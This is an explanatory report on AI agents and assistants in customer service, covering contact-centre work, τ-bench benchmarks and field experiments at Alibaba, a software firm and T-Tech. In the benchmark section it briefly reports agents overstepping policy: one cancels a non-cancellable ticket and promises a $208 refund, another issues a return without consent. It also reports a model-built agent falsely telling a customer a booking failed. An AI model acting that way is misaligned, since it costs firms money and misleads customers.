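# Customer service automation by language models: jobs, service quality, pricing and the enshittification argument

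## How customer service works and how an AI agent handles a request

Customer service is the work a firm does for customers and prospective buyers who need an answer, a correction or a refund. Large firms gather this work in contact centres, which began by handling phone calls and now also handle chat, email, text messages and in-app requests. Since about 2023, many contact centres have added software built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Some of this software drafts replies for an employee to send. A newer kind answers customers directly and can cancel an order or issue a refund with no employee involved.

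Bordeaux (2026), in *Sierra*, a profile of an AI vendor published by the investment firm Contrary, reports that there are more than 17 million customer-service representatives worldwide, that labour makes up 60–80% of a call centre's operating costs, and that the average incoming call costs $10 to $20. Someone making an investor's case for automation has reason to pick high figures, so these are best read as rough estimates.

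### Inside a contact centre

A customer with a problem usually goes through help pages, then a phone menu or chat window, before reaching a human agent, a person whose job is to answer customers. According to Contrary Research, the human agent often works in several systems at once, cannot solve the problem, and transfers the customer to a colleague, to whom the customer has to explain everything again.

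Contact centres sort their human agents into tiers by expertise and by how much of the firm's money they may give away, which is partly why customers get transferred. First-tier agents take all incoming requests and settle the routine ones, and they may be allowed to refund a delivery charge or an item below a set price. Second-tier supervisors and specialists can approve larger refunds and make exceptions, and some firms have a further team for formal complaints or for customers who threaten to leave. The number of tiers and the refund limits vary by firm. The limits guard against fraud and expensive mistakes, though a firm may also profit from making refunds hard to get.

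First-tier customer service work follows scripts. On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, the scripts are decision trees that specify what to reply and what to do next in each common situation, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the screen that human agents use on the same platform. A side panel shows the customer's contact details, order history and earlier conversations, and a searchable library contains stock replies and the procedure for each issue. Both papers report field experiments run with Alibaba, which has a large customer service operation, with some 38,000 service workers in 2024 and up to a million chats a day during sales.

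Many firms hire an outsourcer instead of running their own customer service centres. The outsourcer often answers the firm's customers from the Philippines or India, where wages are lower. Its staff generally follow the client's scripts and work in the client's name, and the client limits how much they may pay out.

People do not stay long in these jobs. Bordeaux puts yearly turnover above 20% even at the best centres. Taobao's human agents are remote gig workers paid by the chat, and their average tenure in Wang and colleagues' sample was 12.5 months. Centres with that much turnover are always training new staff, which is another reason for the scripts.

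Managers judge the work by a few measures. One is how long a contact takes, because the firm pays for time; the average Taobao chat lasted 462 seconds. Another is the rating customers give afterwards, usually out of five. The average rating for Taobao chats was 3.57, but only 17% were rated, so the score reflects a small, self-selected group of customers. A third is whether the customer comes back with the same problem. Taobao multiplies its workers' piece-rate pay by a bonus coefficient for quality, so these measures also affect their wages.

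### Chatbots, AI assistants and AI agents

Software was answering customers long before language models arrived. On Taobao, a customer first reaches a rule-based chatbot, which looks up the order history, sorts the problem into one of its known types and offers a solution from a fixed list. This works when the problem fits one of those types, but a customer whose problem falls between two types, or who explains it in an unexpected way, gets an irrelevant answer or goes to a human agent.

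An AI assistant leaves the human agent in place. The one that Ni and colleagues studied reads the chat, suggests a diagnosis and drafts a message proposing a solution, which the human agent can send, change or ignore. A person remains responsible for what the customer reads and for any money paid.

An AI agent normally handles the conversation without a human representative. A chatbot built on a decision tree only matches a request to one of its branches, but an AI agent can understand wording its developers didn't foresee, ask its own questions and choose an action. As a result, nobody can predict what it will do by reading its rules in advance, as they could with a decision tree.

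### One refund request from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a collection of simulated service cases for testing AI agents, includes one that shows the steps well. A fictional customer, Mei Davis, has received an order from an online shop. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more, but she wants to know how much each would save.

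A live system first triages requests, because some should not go to the AI agent. When Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao in August 2024, the platform sent it only standardised issues, which made up less than 10% of all chats, and left the rest to human agents.

The AI agent is built on a language model, which by itself produces only text. Its developers therefore give it a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it needs. When the model writes a tool's name and inputs, ordinary software carries out that operation in the firm's database and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, then calls another tool or writes a message to the customer. The shop in *τ-bench* has fifteen tools, of which seven change the records and eight look things up, do arithmetic or hand the customer to a human agent.

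The agent also needs the firm's rules. In this small shop, they fit into the instructions the model receives at the start. A real firm's rules can fill hundreds of documents, which the agent must search while the customer waits. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this difficulty with an imaginary bank that has roughly 700 interlinked documents, some for customers and some for staff only. The average request to this bank draws on 18.6 documents, according to *τ-knowledge* (2026), an article by Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, which sells AI agents for customer service.

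The agent next finds Davis by her email address, or by name and postcode, and opens her order, which shows that the goods have arrived and that the bottle cost $54.04. The shop accepts only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. Returning the bottle would save her $54.04, and the exchange would save her $41.64. A correct agent tells her both figures, proposes the return and waits for her consent, which the policy requires before the agent changes anything.

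When she agrees, the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card, and the order's status becomes "return requested". A mistake at this point costs somebody money. The tools enforce some rules themselves. The exchange tool, for example, returns an error if the order has not been delivered. Other rules, such as how many free bags an airline allows each class of passenger, exist only in the written policy, so a wrong charge is prevented only if the model reads the policy correctly.

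If the AI agent cannot finish handling a request, the last step is to escalate it to a human agent. On Taobao, a human supervised each of the AI agent's chats and could step in at any time. Monitoring software raised an alert when the issue was beyond the AI agent or the customer was getting angry. The Alibaba experiments measured, among other things, how these handovers affected service quality.

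*When Should Service Agents Reconsider? (2026)* lists the features that make a request hard for software: goals that depend on one another, fallback instructions, confirmations, and actions that change the account. Davis's ordinary request about a water bottle has all of these features.

### When is a contact solved?

Firms and vendors describe the performance of AI agents with four terms that are easy to confuse. *Containment* is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. *Resolution* means that the customer's problem is solved, and the resolution rate is the share of contacts in which this happens. An *escalation* is the transfer of a contact from the AI agent to a human agent. A *repeat contact* occurs when a customer comes back about the same problem within a set time, which firms use as a sign that the first attempt failed.

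Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 chats. It escalates 400, and the other 600 end without a human agent, so containment is 60%. But 150 of those 600 customers either give up or come back a few days later with the same complaint, so the AI agent resolved 450 chats, or 45%. A company could accurately report either percentage in a press release. The lower one is harder to establish because, although the records show which customers returned, a customer who gave up looks the same in the log as a satisfied one.

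Some ways of raising containment lower resolution. An AI agent that never offered customers a human agent would reach 100% containment even if it solved nothing. *RehearsalBench (2026)*, a set of simulated bank contact centres in which AI models propose changes to the operation, deals with this by putting a money cost on every repeat or lost contact and setting a minimum service requirement.

An AI agent's failure rate also means little without a human rate to compare it with. On Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and human agents handled nearly all of those chats. The imaginary AI agent above fails only 25% of its contained customers (150 of 600), but that probably doesn't show it is better, because it kept the easy cases and escalated the difficult ones. A fair comparison needs human agents working on the same kind of request. Not every repeat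 contact is a failure, since a customer who writes again on the fifth day to ask where the refund is may have received good service on the first. Rates also depend on the time window, and Ni and colleagues count returns within three days, or for some purposes ten minutes, so their rates aren't directly comparable with a seven-day figure.

### Reliability and τ-bench

A firm receives requests like Davis's thousands of times, in different words, and needs the same correct answer each time. *τ-bench* measures how reliably an agent gives correct answers. A second language model plays the customer, following a script the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the shop's database matches the one correct end state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information, such as the two sums in Davis's case. There is no partial credit. The first version had 115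 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its retail failures by hand. More than half came from wrong details in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, a quarter from breaking or misreading the rules, and the rest from finishing only part of a longer request. When they removed the policy from the model's instructions, its retail success rate fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that it had mostly been relying on common sense about how shops work. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

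Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") measures an agent's consistency as the chance that it succeeds on *all* of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would then succeed twice in a row 81% of the time, and eight times in a row only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time.

The 43% figure assumes that all requests are equally hard, which is the worst case for an agent with a 90% average. If the agent instead always succeeded on nine requests in ten and always failed on the tenth, pass^8 would be 90%. Real agents fall between these extremes, as the results below show. The last column gives the value expected if all requests were equally hard.

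| Test | Model | Right on one attempt | Right on every attempt | Prediction if all tasks were equally hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | under 25% (8 attempts) | 2% | Yao and colleagues |
| τ-Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) | 0.4% | Sierra |
| τ-Banking, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) | 2% | Sierra |

If an AI agent's failures cluster in certain kinds of request, triage can send those requests to human agents and leave the rest to the AI agent. Failures scattered at random across all requests are much harder to plan around. *Bank-World (2026)*, a separate test of banking work, found both patterns. Of 25 tasks with several turns of conversation, a Grok model solved 22 at least once but none on all eight attempts, while a model called Sol solved 14 at least once and five on all eight. A bank would find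 Sol easier to use, even though Grok solved a wider range of tasks.

Sierra has extended the benchmark several times. τ², which Sierra says it released in June 2025, added telecom support, where the customer also has to act, for example by changing phone settings. *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added the document-heavy banking domain and live voice calls, and repaired faulty tasks in the older domains.

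Those older domains no longer separate good models from one another. *GRADUS (2026)* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 averaged 90% across the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ², and 82% when a task counted only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* airline leaderboard, last run on 20 November 2026, the top score was 80.0% and the twentieth was 76.7%, a gap not much wider than the variation between runs of a single model. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the test itself. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because the others had wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or similar faults. The best model on this reduced set scored 83.1%.

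AI agents have become better at handling banking requests. The best model passed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt in March 2026 and 37.4% in May. By the start of December, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, so even the best model still failed about half the tasks on a single attempt. Sierra ran the earlier tests and Artificial Analysis the later ones, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the best score doubled in nine months, which is too large a change for differences in set-up alone to explain.

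Spoken conversation is even harder for AI agents. *τ-Voice* found that voice agents kept only 30–45% of text agents' performance on calls with background noise and varied accents. But Barres, one of the benchmark's designers, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of their gap with the simpler text models in about eight months.

Such scores can overstate or understate how well an AI agent would perform in a real contact centre. In many airline tasks the right answer is to refuse, so an agent that refused every request would pass all of those tasks. In an example from OpenRouter, a customer asks to cancel a non-cancellable ticket. GPT-4o mini correctly refused in one run, but in another run of the same task it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund. An agent can also reach the correct end state while breaking procedure, for example by issuing a return without the customer's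 consent, so *CXBench (2026)* scores procedure and outcome separately. Other flaws lower an agent's score. On the same leaderboard, a model fails a task if it states a saving to the cent where the checker expects a round figure, and the simulated customer sometimes hangs up before the agent has finished. *Lost in Simulation (2026)* argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

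A benchmark score is also different from a resolution rate. An agent that correctly refuses a refund passes the test, but the customer may well write again the next day, and the firm will record a repeat contact.

The newest test in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), measures how well AI models can build these agents. It gave the models manuals, old support transcripts, fee tables, a client to question and a budget for running costs, as a firm would give a contractor. Each model had to build a complete service agent, which then faced simulated customers. The best model, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the cases. The models mostly searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, and hardly ever asked the client a question, even when a single question would have supplied a missing rule. One of their agents told a customer that a booking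 "did not go through" when it had. A human expert who had the correct rules and a model's help built agents that passed 82.2% within the same cost limits.

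## AI that assists human agents: who works faster and who does not

An AI assistant is the cautious way to use a language model in a contact centre, because a human agent reads every suggestion before a customer can see it and can edit or ignore it. Several large firms have let researchers measure how this affects the work, in two cases by following thousands of employees.

### Technical support with GPT-3, 2020–21

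*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 human agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States with questions about payroll, taxes or logging in. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, some for the company itself and others for outsourcers. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

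The tool dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Its vendor started with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on past customer chats, labeled with how long each took and whether it solved the problem. The vendor gave more weight to chats by top performers and also trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right technical document. The tool offered no suggestion on topics with too little training data.

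The company had to introduce the tool gradually because two employees of the vendor ran all the training sessions and the budget covered a limited number of users. In October 2020 about 5% of an average team had access, and by January 2021 about 70% did. This staggered rollout allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to calculate how much each human agent's monthly results changed after they got the tool, and subtract the change over the same months among agents without it. They also adjusted for time in the job, since new staff improve anyway.

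Managers chose which agents got the AI tool first, and those agents were already resolving more chats, 2.0 an hour against 1.7 for agents who never got access. Comparing changes in performance instead of levels removes a fixed difference like this, but it would not correct for managers choosing agents who were about to improve anyway. A small randomised pilot in August 2020, with about 50 workers, gave similar results. It is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would normally be, because the researchers had no data on its control group and had to compare the treated workers with everyone else.

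Before getting the tool, the average human agent handled 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or 1.97 an hour. The tool raised the number resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. (The 14% still quoted comes from the 2023 working paper with the same title.) Each chat became 8.5% shorter, but agents handled about 15% more chats per hour, so they must also have been handling more of them at the same time. The share resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance, and customers' survey scores hardly changed.

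Most of the gain went to weaker and newer staff. The researchers ranked everyone by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction in the months before the tool arrived. With the tool, the weakest fifth resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change. People in their first month gained 0.7 resolved chats an hour, and people with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New staff with the tool went from 1.8 resolved chats an hour to 2.5 in two months, compared with eight to ten months for new staff without it.

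Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly for the strongest fifth of agents, as did quality scores for the longest-serving agents. These declines were statistically significant.

Customers also became more polite. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of each customer's messages from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18, about half a standard deviation. The share of chats in which customers asked to speak to a manager fell by nearly a quarter, from about 6%. Survey scores did not rise, so customers seem to have been more polite but no more satisfied.

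Staff turnover also fell. Among agents with under six months in the job, the share who left dropped by about 10 percentage points from a base of 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust this result less than the others, because a person leaves only once, so they could not compare the same person before and after getting the tool. Managers may also have given the tool to people they expected to stay. If the effect is real, it matters to employers, because industry estimates put the cost of replacing a human agent in the United States at $10,000 to $20,000.

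### Does the tool spread the habits of the best agents?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool spreads the best human agents' practices to everyone else. Experienced support staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which question to ask first when a customer says "I can't log in". A model trained on their chats can reproduce some of this knowledge for new colleagues who haven't learned it yet. If so, novices should gain a lot and the best agents little, because the tool only suggests methods they already use.

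The text of the agents' chats also supports the idea. The researchers measured how similar the writing of strong and weak human agents was, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The similarity stayed at 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it, mainly because the weaker agents changed how they wrote. The shift is sizeable, since the top agents' own chats from before and after the tool score only 0.67 against each other. But customers' questions may have changed over the same period, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

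Software outages also provide evidence that agents learned from the AI tool. On 10 September 2020, an engineer at the vendor crashed the system during a load test, and almost nobody received suggestions for some hours. During such outages, agents who had used the tool for three months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, while those who had used it for one month were barely faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, and the estimates are imprecise because outages were rare.

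The third finding is that the tool shortened chats on moderately rare topics by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common topics, payroll and account access. Even novices can already handle common requests such as password resets, so the tool helps most with questions that appear often in its training data but that the agent has rarely handled.

This does not explain why the best human agents got worse, since a tool that only gave them their own methods would have given them no reason to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted them, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Top performers did follow more suggestions as the months passed, at the same pace as everyone else. But the study did not distinguish copied suggestions from retyped ones. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points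 out that it is therefore unclear whether the best agents relied on the tool too much or failed to adapt its wording to what they knew.

### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba's test of an AI assistant on Taobao gives firmer evidence on average effects, because the company assigned the tool at random. The test involved 5,940 human agents in their first year of work, of whom 2,895 had the assistant for four weeks from 23 January 2024. Their work differed from American software support. Customers mostly asked about refunds and shipping fees, a chat lasted under eight minutes, and a human agent typically had two or three open at once. The assistant ran on Alibaba's Qwen models and gave its suggestions as two lines of text.

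On an average day, human agents with access used a suggestion in 29% of their chats, usually without editing it. About 18% never used one and 6% used one every time. Ni and colleagues therefore report two effects. The effect of *access* compares everyone who had the tool with everyone who did not. The effect of *use* is the effect of access divided by the extra use that access caused. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points out of five and, in the same data, raised use by 22.8 percentage points. Using suggestions in every chat rather than in none would therefore raise ratings by about 0.18 points (0.042 / 0.228).

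Access also cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change, which Ni and colleagues attribute to the platform's rules. The tool helped human agents understand requests sooner and explain themselves better, but it gave them no new authority, so a customer who was not entitled to a refund still did not get one. Ratings rose even though repeat contacts did not fall, which is a reason to check both.

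The results varied a great deal with skill, which Ni and colleagues measured by each agent's average customer rating in the four weeks before the test. The table gives the effect of access for each fifth of agents, ranked by this measure.

| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) | Repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
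| Weakest | 39% | −5.7% | +0.81 | no change |
| Second | 25% | no clear change | +0.19 | no clear change |
| Middle | 22% | −2.3% | +0.08 | no clear change |
| Fourth | 18% | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Strongest | 18% | no clear change | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

All groups of agents, including the strongest fifth, identified customers' problems faster with the tool. Ni and colleagues estimate that with a suggestion in every chat, the weakest fifth would answer customers' messages about 12% faster and the strongest fifth 9% slower. The strongest fifth slowed down later in the chat, after the stage at which the tool made its suggestions. They also spent more time in other chats before returning to a waiting customer, although that estimate is imprecise, and more of their customers wrote again within ten minutes.

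Ni and colleagues conclude that the tool probably disrupted the way top performers handle several chats at once. They present this explanation as consistent with their data and do not claim to have proved it, but they found little support for other causes. The strongest fifth of agents dealt with much the same mix of problems as the others, had no more chats open than comparable agents without the tool, and did not take longer to decide whether to accept a suggestion. They also did not rely on the tool too heavily, since they used it less than half as often as the weakest fifth, which counts against the idea that good agents become lazy, at least on Taobao.

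Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean. The average person had only about 37 rated chats in the four weeks used for the ranking, and single ratings vary so much that chance alone typically shifts such an average by about 0.3 points. So some of the top fifth had a lucky month and some of the bottom fifth an unlucky one, and both groups would have drifted back towards the middle without any tool. Comparing them with people of the same rank in the control group would remove this drift, but the regression table for these results lists adjustments for each person, each day, workload and customer type, with no separate trend for each fifth.

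The effect sizes are also hard to believe. The strongest fifth of agents used suggestions in 18% of their chats, so for their average to fall by 0.28, each of those chats would have to lose about 1.5 points out of five. That is a large drop for two lines of text that agents could ignore, although a delay in one chat can also hold up an agent's other open chats.

The direction of the result is easier to accept because the American study also found a small loss of quality among the top performers. That study's results by time in the job are more convincing than any ranking by performance, since a lucky month can raise an agent's ranking but can't change when they started.

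The Alibaba results also bear on the idea that these tools spread the best agents' habits. Ni and colleagues describe a system trained on service chats, order details and customer information, and do not mention giving extra weight to top performers' work. The system still helped the weakest agents most. A competent draft helps any agent who would have written a worse one, regardless of whose work the model learned from.

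### Other experiments and newer models

A third field experiment, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, covered 138 human agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with AI suggestions replied 22% faster, and the estimated reduction in reply time for a brand-new employee was about 70%. Having the tool was worth nearly five months of experience. The mood of customers who wanted to cancel a subscription improved noticeably, but the mood of those with a repeated complaint barely improved, because an assistant cannot fix a recurring problem such as failed deliveries. Some customers who had already dealt with a chatbot took a very fast reply to mean that they were still talking to one, and a slower answer improved their mood.

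The newest model in these three experiments is the Qwen version that Alibaba used in early 2024, which is old by late-2026 standards. More recent evidence comes from outside customer service. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that AI raised productivity more for less-educated participants than for better-educated ones. All participants then did a follow-up task without AI. The less-educated participants who had earlier used AI did slightly better on it, by 0.17 standard deviations, so they had not become dependent on the tool. This agrees with the American outage results, though such an experiment cannot show what happens after years of use.

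Experienced staff gained little from GPT-3 because they could already write replies as good as the ones it offered. A model that knows more than they do could help them too, but a firm with such a model might let it answer customers alone.

### Why higher productivity does not settle the number of jobs

If each human agent resolves 15% more chats an hour, a firm needs fewer agents for the same number of chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have handled its chats with 12% fewer working hours, assuming customers asked for help no more often than before. But some people put up with a problem because they expect a long wait and a poor answer, and they may start asking if support gets quicker. The firm would then have more chats to handle, and could end up with as many staff as before, or more.

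When the tool lets a novice with two months' experience perform like someone with more than six, a firm has less reason to pay extra for experience and may prefer to hire beginners. Some contact centres now have skilled staff review AI suggestions and write better ones. If fewer people leave, the firm also advertises fewer vacancies, even when its headcount stays the same.

The tool's effect on pay is unclear. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and they thought the tool had probably raised them. They also warned that firms usually raise targets when too many people meet them, which would leave staff doing more work for the same money. The researchers had no data on wages or the company's total staffing, so they could not check these claims.

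The best human agents' chats help train the tool that makes their skill less scarce. According to the American study, the agents receive no extra pay for this. If they come to rely on the tool's suggestions, they will produce fewer new solutions for later versions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of the tool getting worse, but they observed it for only a short time.

A firm can also go beyond assistance. Alibaba gave its assistant to all of Taobao's human agents on 20 February 2024, the day after the experiment ended. By August it was testing the supervised AI agent that Wang and colleagues studied.

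## AI agents that deal with customers directly: what happens to service

Alibaba's test of an AI agent on Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024 is the most informative experiment so far on how AI agents affect the customers they serve. Most trials compare a new AI agent with an older chatbot, but Alibaba compared its AI agent with human service workers and chose at random which of these workers would work with the AI agent.

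The company gave the AI agent to 302 human agents and left another 345 to work as before. In both groups, it labelled the standardised requests that suited the AI agent, so Wang and colleagues could compare the AI agent's chats with the same kinds of chat handled by people. As in the American study of technical support, they compared changes in performance instead of levels, using records from the two weeks before the test. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432, or 5.8%, suited the AI agent.

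### Faster chats, lower ratings

Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2%, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly. That average combines two opposite results.

Chats that suited the AI agent became 16.8% shorter, and their average customer rating fell by 0.412 points out of five, about as much as if one customer in ten had given one star instead of five. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent had little effect on whether problems got solved. But the estimate is imprecise and fits anything from no change to a rise of about five points, so the experiment rules out a large loss of resolution but not a small one. Repeating the calculation hour by hour instead of day by day gave a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

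In the chats that stayed with human agents, ratings rose by 0.091 points, or by a smaller 0.058 in the hour-by-hour calculation, and length fell by 1.8%. Wang and colleagues think the AI agent took over some of the load, which let the human agents concentrate. Activity logs support this, since these human agents switched away from a customer slightly less often than the control group. But they were away for only about six seconds less per chat, out of an average of 213, which seems too little to explain the improvement in ratings.

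The overall rating barely moved because a large loss in the few chats the AI agent handled offset a small gain in the many that people handled. If both effects stayed the same size as the AI agent took on more work, the net effect on the average would turn negative once the agent handled about 18% of chats (0.412 × 0.18 ≈ 0.091 × 0.82). This threshold is rough, because the relief for human agents might grow too. A firm that plans to give an AI agent most of its contacts cannot assume its overall quality would hold up as Taobao's did.

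### Four ways an AI agent's chat could go

The AI agent finished 35% of its chats alone, and human agents took over the rest. Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 of the AI agent's chats into four groups by whether and why a human agent stepped in. They paired each chat with a similar one from the control group, matching on the topic, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the human agent's record.

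| What happened | Share of the AI agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts within seven days | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: software detected a request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation: software detected a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Human-initiated escalation: the supervisor stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
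| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

The changes in chat length in the table differ from the published ones because Wang and colleagues estimated them on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. They report that chats with no escalation were 64.6% shorter, but a coefficient of −0.646 means that these chats lasted e^−0.646 ≈ 0.52 times as long, or about 48% shorter. The same correction changes the 16.8% reduction to 15.5%.

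Technical escalations worked well. These customers spent longer in the chat, because the AI agent's attempt added to the time they spent with a human agent, but they were as satisfied as customers who had a person from the start and no more likely to contact support again.

Customers in emotional escalations fared worst, with ratings 0.93 points below those of the matched chats. That gap probably overstates the damage done by the AI agent, because the group contains only customers who became annoyed or suspicious, while the matched chats include many who stayed calm. Some of the annoyed customers would have become annoyed with a person too. The estimate also depends on only 446 rated chats across both groups.

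Customers rated chats the AI agent handled without escalation 0.86 points lower than similar chats handled by people. This group should contain the AI agent's best work, because neither the monitoring software nor the supervisor had flagged a problem. The group is large, so it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total loss in ratings.

### Why human agents could not always repair the damage

Wang and colleagues found that human agents put less effort into emotional escalations than technical ones. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations and 10.0 in technical ones. The researchers also used a language model to score the messages. Proposed solutions scored 1.71 out of three in emotional escalations and 1.86 in technical ones, and agents were rated proactive in 44% and 57.5% of cases, respectively. Empathy scores were about the same. The researchers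 compare the lower effort to learned helplessness, in which people give up after finding that their efforts make no difference.

These differences are small compared with the loss of almost a full point in ratings, so most of the harm was probably done before the human agent arrived. The software tended to raise emotional alerts late in a chat, after the customer's messages had turned hostile. Supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so much earlier, and their customers gave better ratings. But the timing of takeovers was not randomly assigned, so these supervisors may also have picked chats that were easier to rescue.

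The way Taobao paid supervisors may have made things worse. They earned the same for each chat they supervised whether the AI agent finished it or they had to take over, so taking over a chat with an angry customer was extra work for no extra money.

A firm could have specialists supervise its AI agent, and they might notice trouble sooner. But they would spend their days with customers the agent had already annoyed, and might lose touch with ordinary service work. At Taobao, the same people supervised the AI agent and handled their own chats, which may explain the small improvement in those chats. Wang and colleagues do not recommend one arrangement over the other.

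### Equally well served but less satisfied

A rating reflects how the customer felt during the chat, while a repeat contact mostly shows whether the problem persisted. Suppose two customers each receive a correct refund, one from a person who apologises and explains the delay, the other with an accurate stock reply. Neither has a reason to write again, but the first may give five stars and the second three.

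Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in chats without escalation to the AI agent's communication style. They did not test this directly, but inferred it by elimination because repeat contacts did not change.

Customers may also react to the fact that they are dealing with a machine. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which AI callers sold a loan renewal as successfully as proficient human callers. When the AI callers made the same offer but announced at the start that they were AI, their success rate fell by 80%, and customers rated them less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

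Experiments with AI assistants suggest that AI-written text does not necessarily put customers off when a person sends it. In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, replies that human agents sent with AI suggestions scored higher for empathy, information and solutions than replies sent without them, with the largest gain in empathy, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. On Taobao, the AI assistant slightly raised ratings. But the human agents could reject bad drafts, so these results do not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having a person check it.

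The service may also have been worse, because the rate of repeat contacts does not count customers who gave up or accepted a smaller refund than they were owed.

The Taobao results have other limits. Alibaba built the AI agent in May 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The requests were all standardised and a person supervised every chat, so the results do not show how the AI agent would have done alone or on harder problems. The 17% of chats with a rating may not represent the rest, although that share was similar in both groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely. Alibaba began giving the AI agent to all its human agents on 1 September 2024, the day after the test ended.

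### Trials with newer models

In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) compared a system at the technology company T-Tech with human agents working without AI, with about 15,000 customers in each group. The system learned to operate the support software from records of human agents using it. A second model estimates how likely a person would be to approve each important step, such as sending a message or closing the chat, and the system hands over to a human agent when the estimate is too low.

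The system completed 45% of sessions alone and cut human agents' working time per customer by 39%, from 227 seconds to 139. In a blind review, its cases were about as correct as those handled by people. Asking a person for help before a doubtful step could avoid the late handovers that went badly on Taobao. But Borovkov and colleagues do not list customer ratings among their measures, so the trial cannot show whether customers liked the service.

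The system was better at operating the software than at writing to customers. At an earlier stage, when human agents had to approve its important steps, they accepted 87% of the clicks it proposed but only 51% of the messages it drafted. However, 37% of the rejections concerned personal preferences or optional steps rather than errors.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, tested another T-Tech system, which answers questions about a programme that rewards customers for inviting friends. Its model, a version of Qwen3.6 trained further on past support chats, can look up records but cannot change them. For eight days the company randomly assigned customers to either this agent or its existing scripted chatbot, producing about 35,000 conversations to compare.

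The AI agent passed fewer customers to human agents than the chatbot did, raising containment from 63.3% to 80.8%. This did not leave more customers with unsolved problems, as repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the AI agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the chatbot's. But some customers only came back later, and within five days 39.8% of the AI agent's customers had returned, compared with 42.7% of the chatbot's. The gap in repeat contacts therefore shrank from 5.2 points to 2.9.

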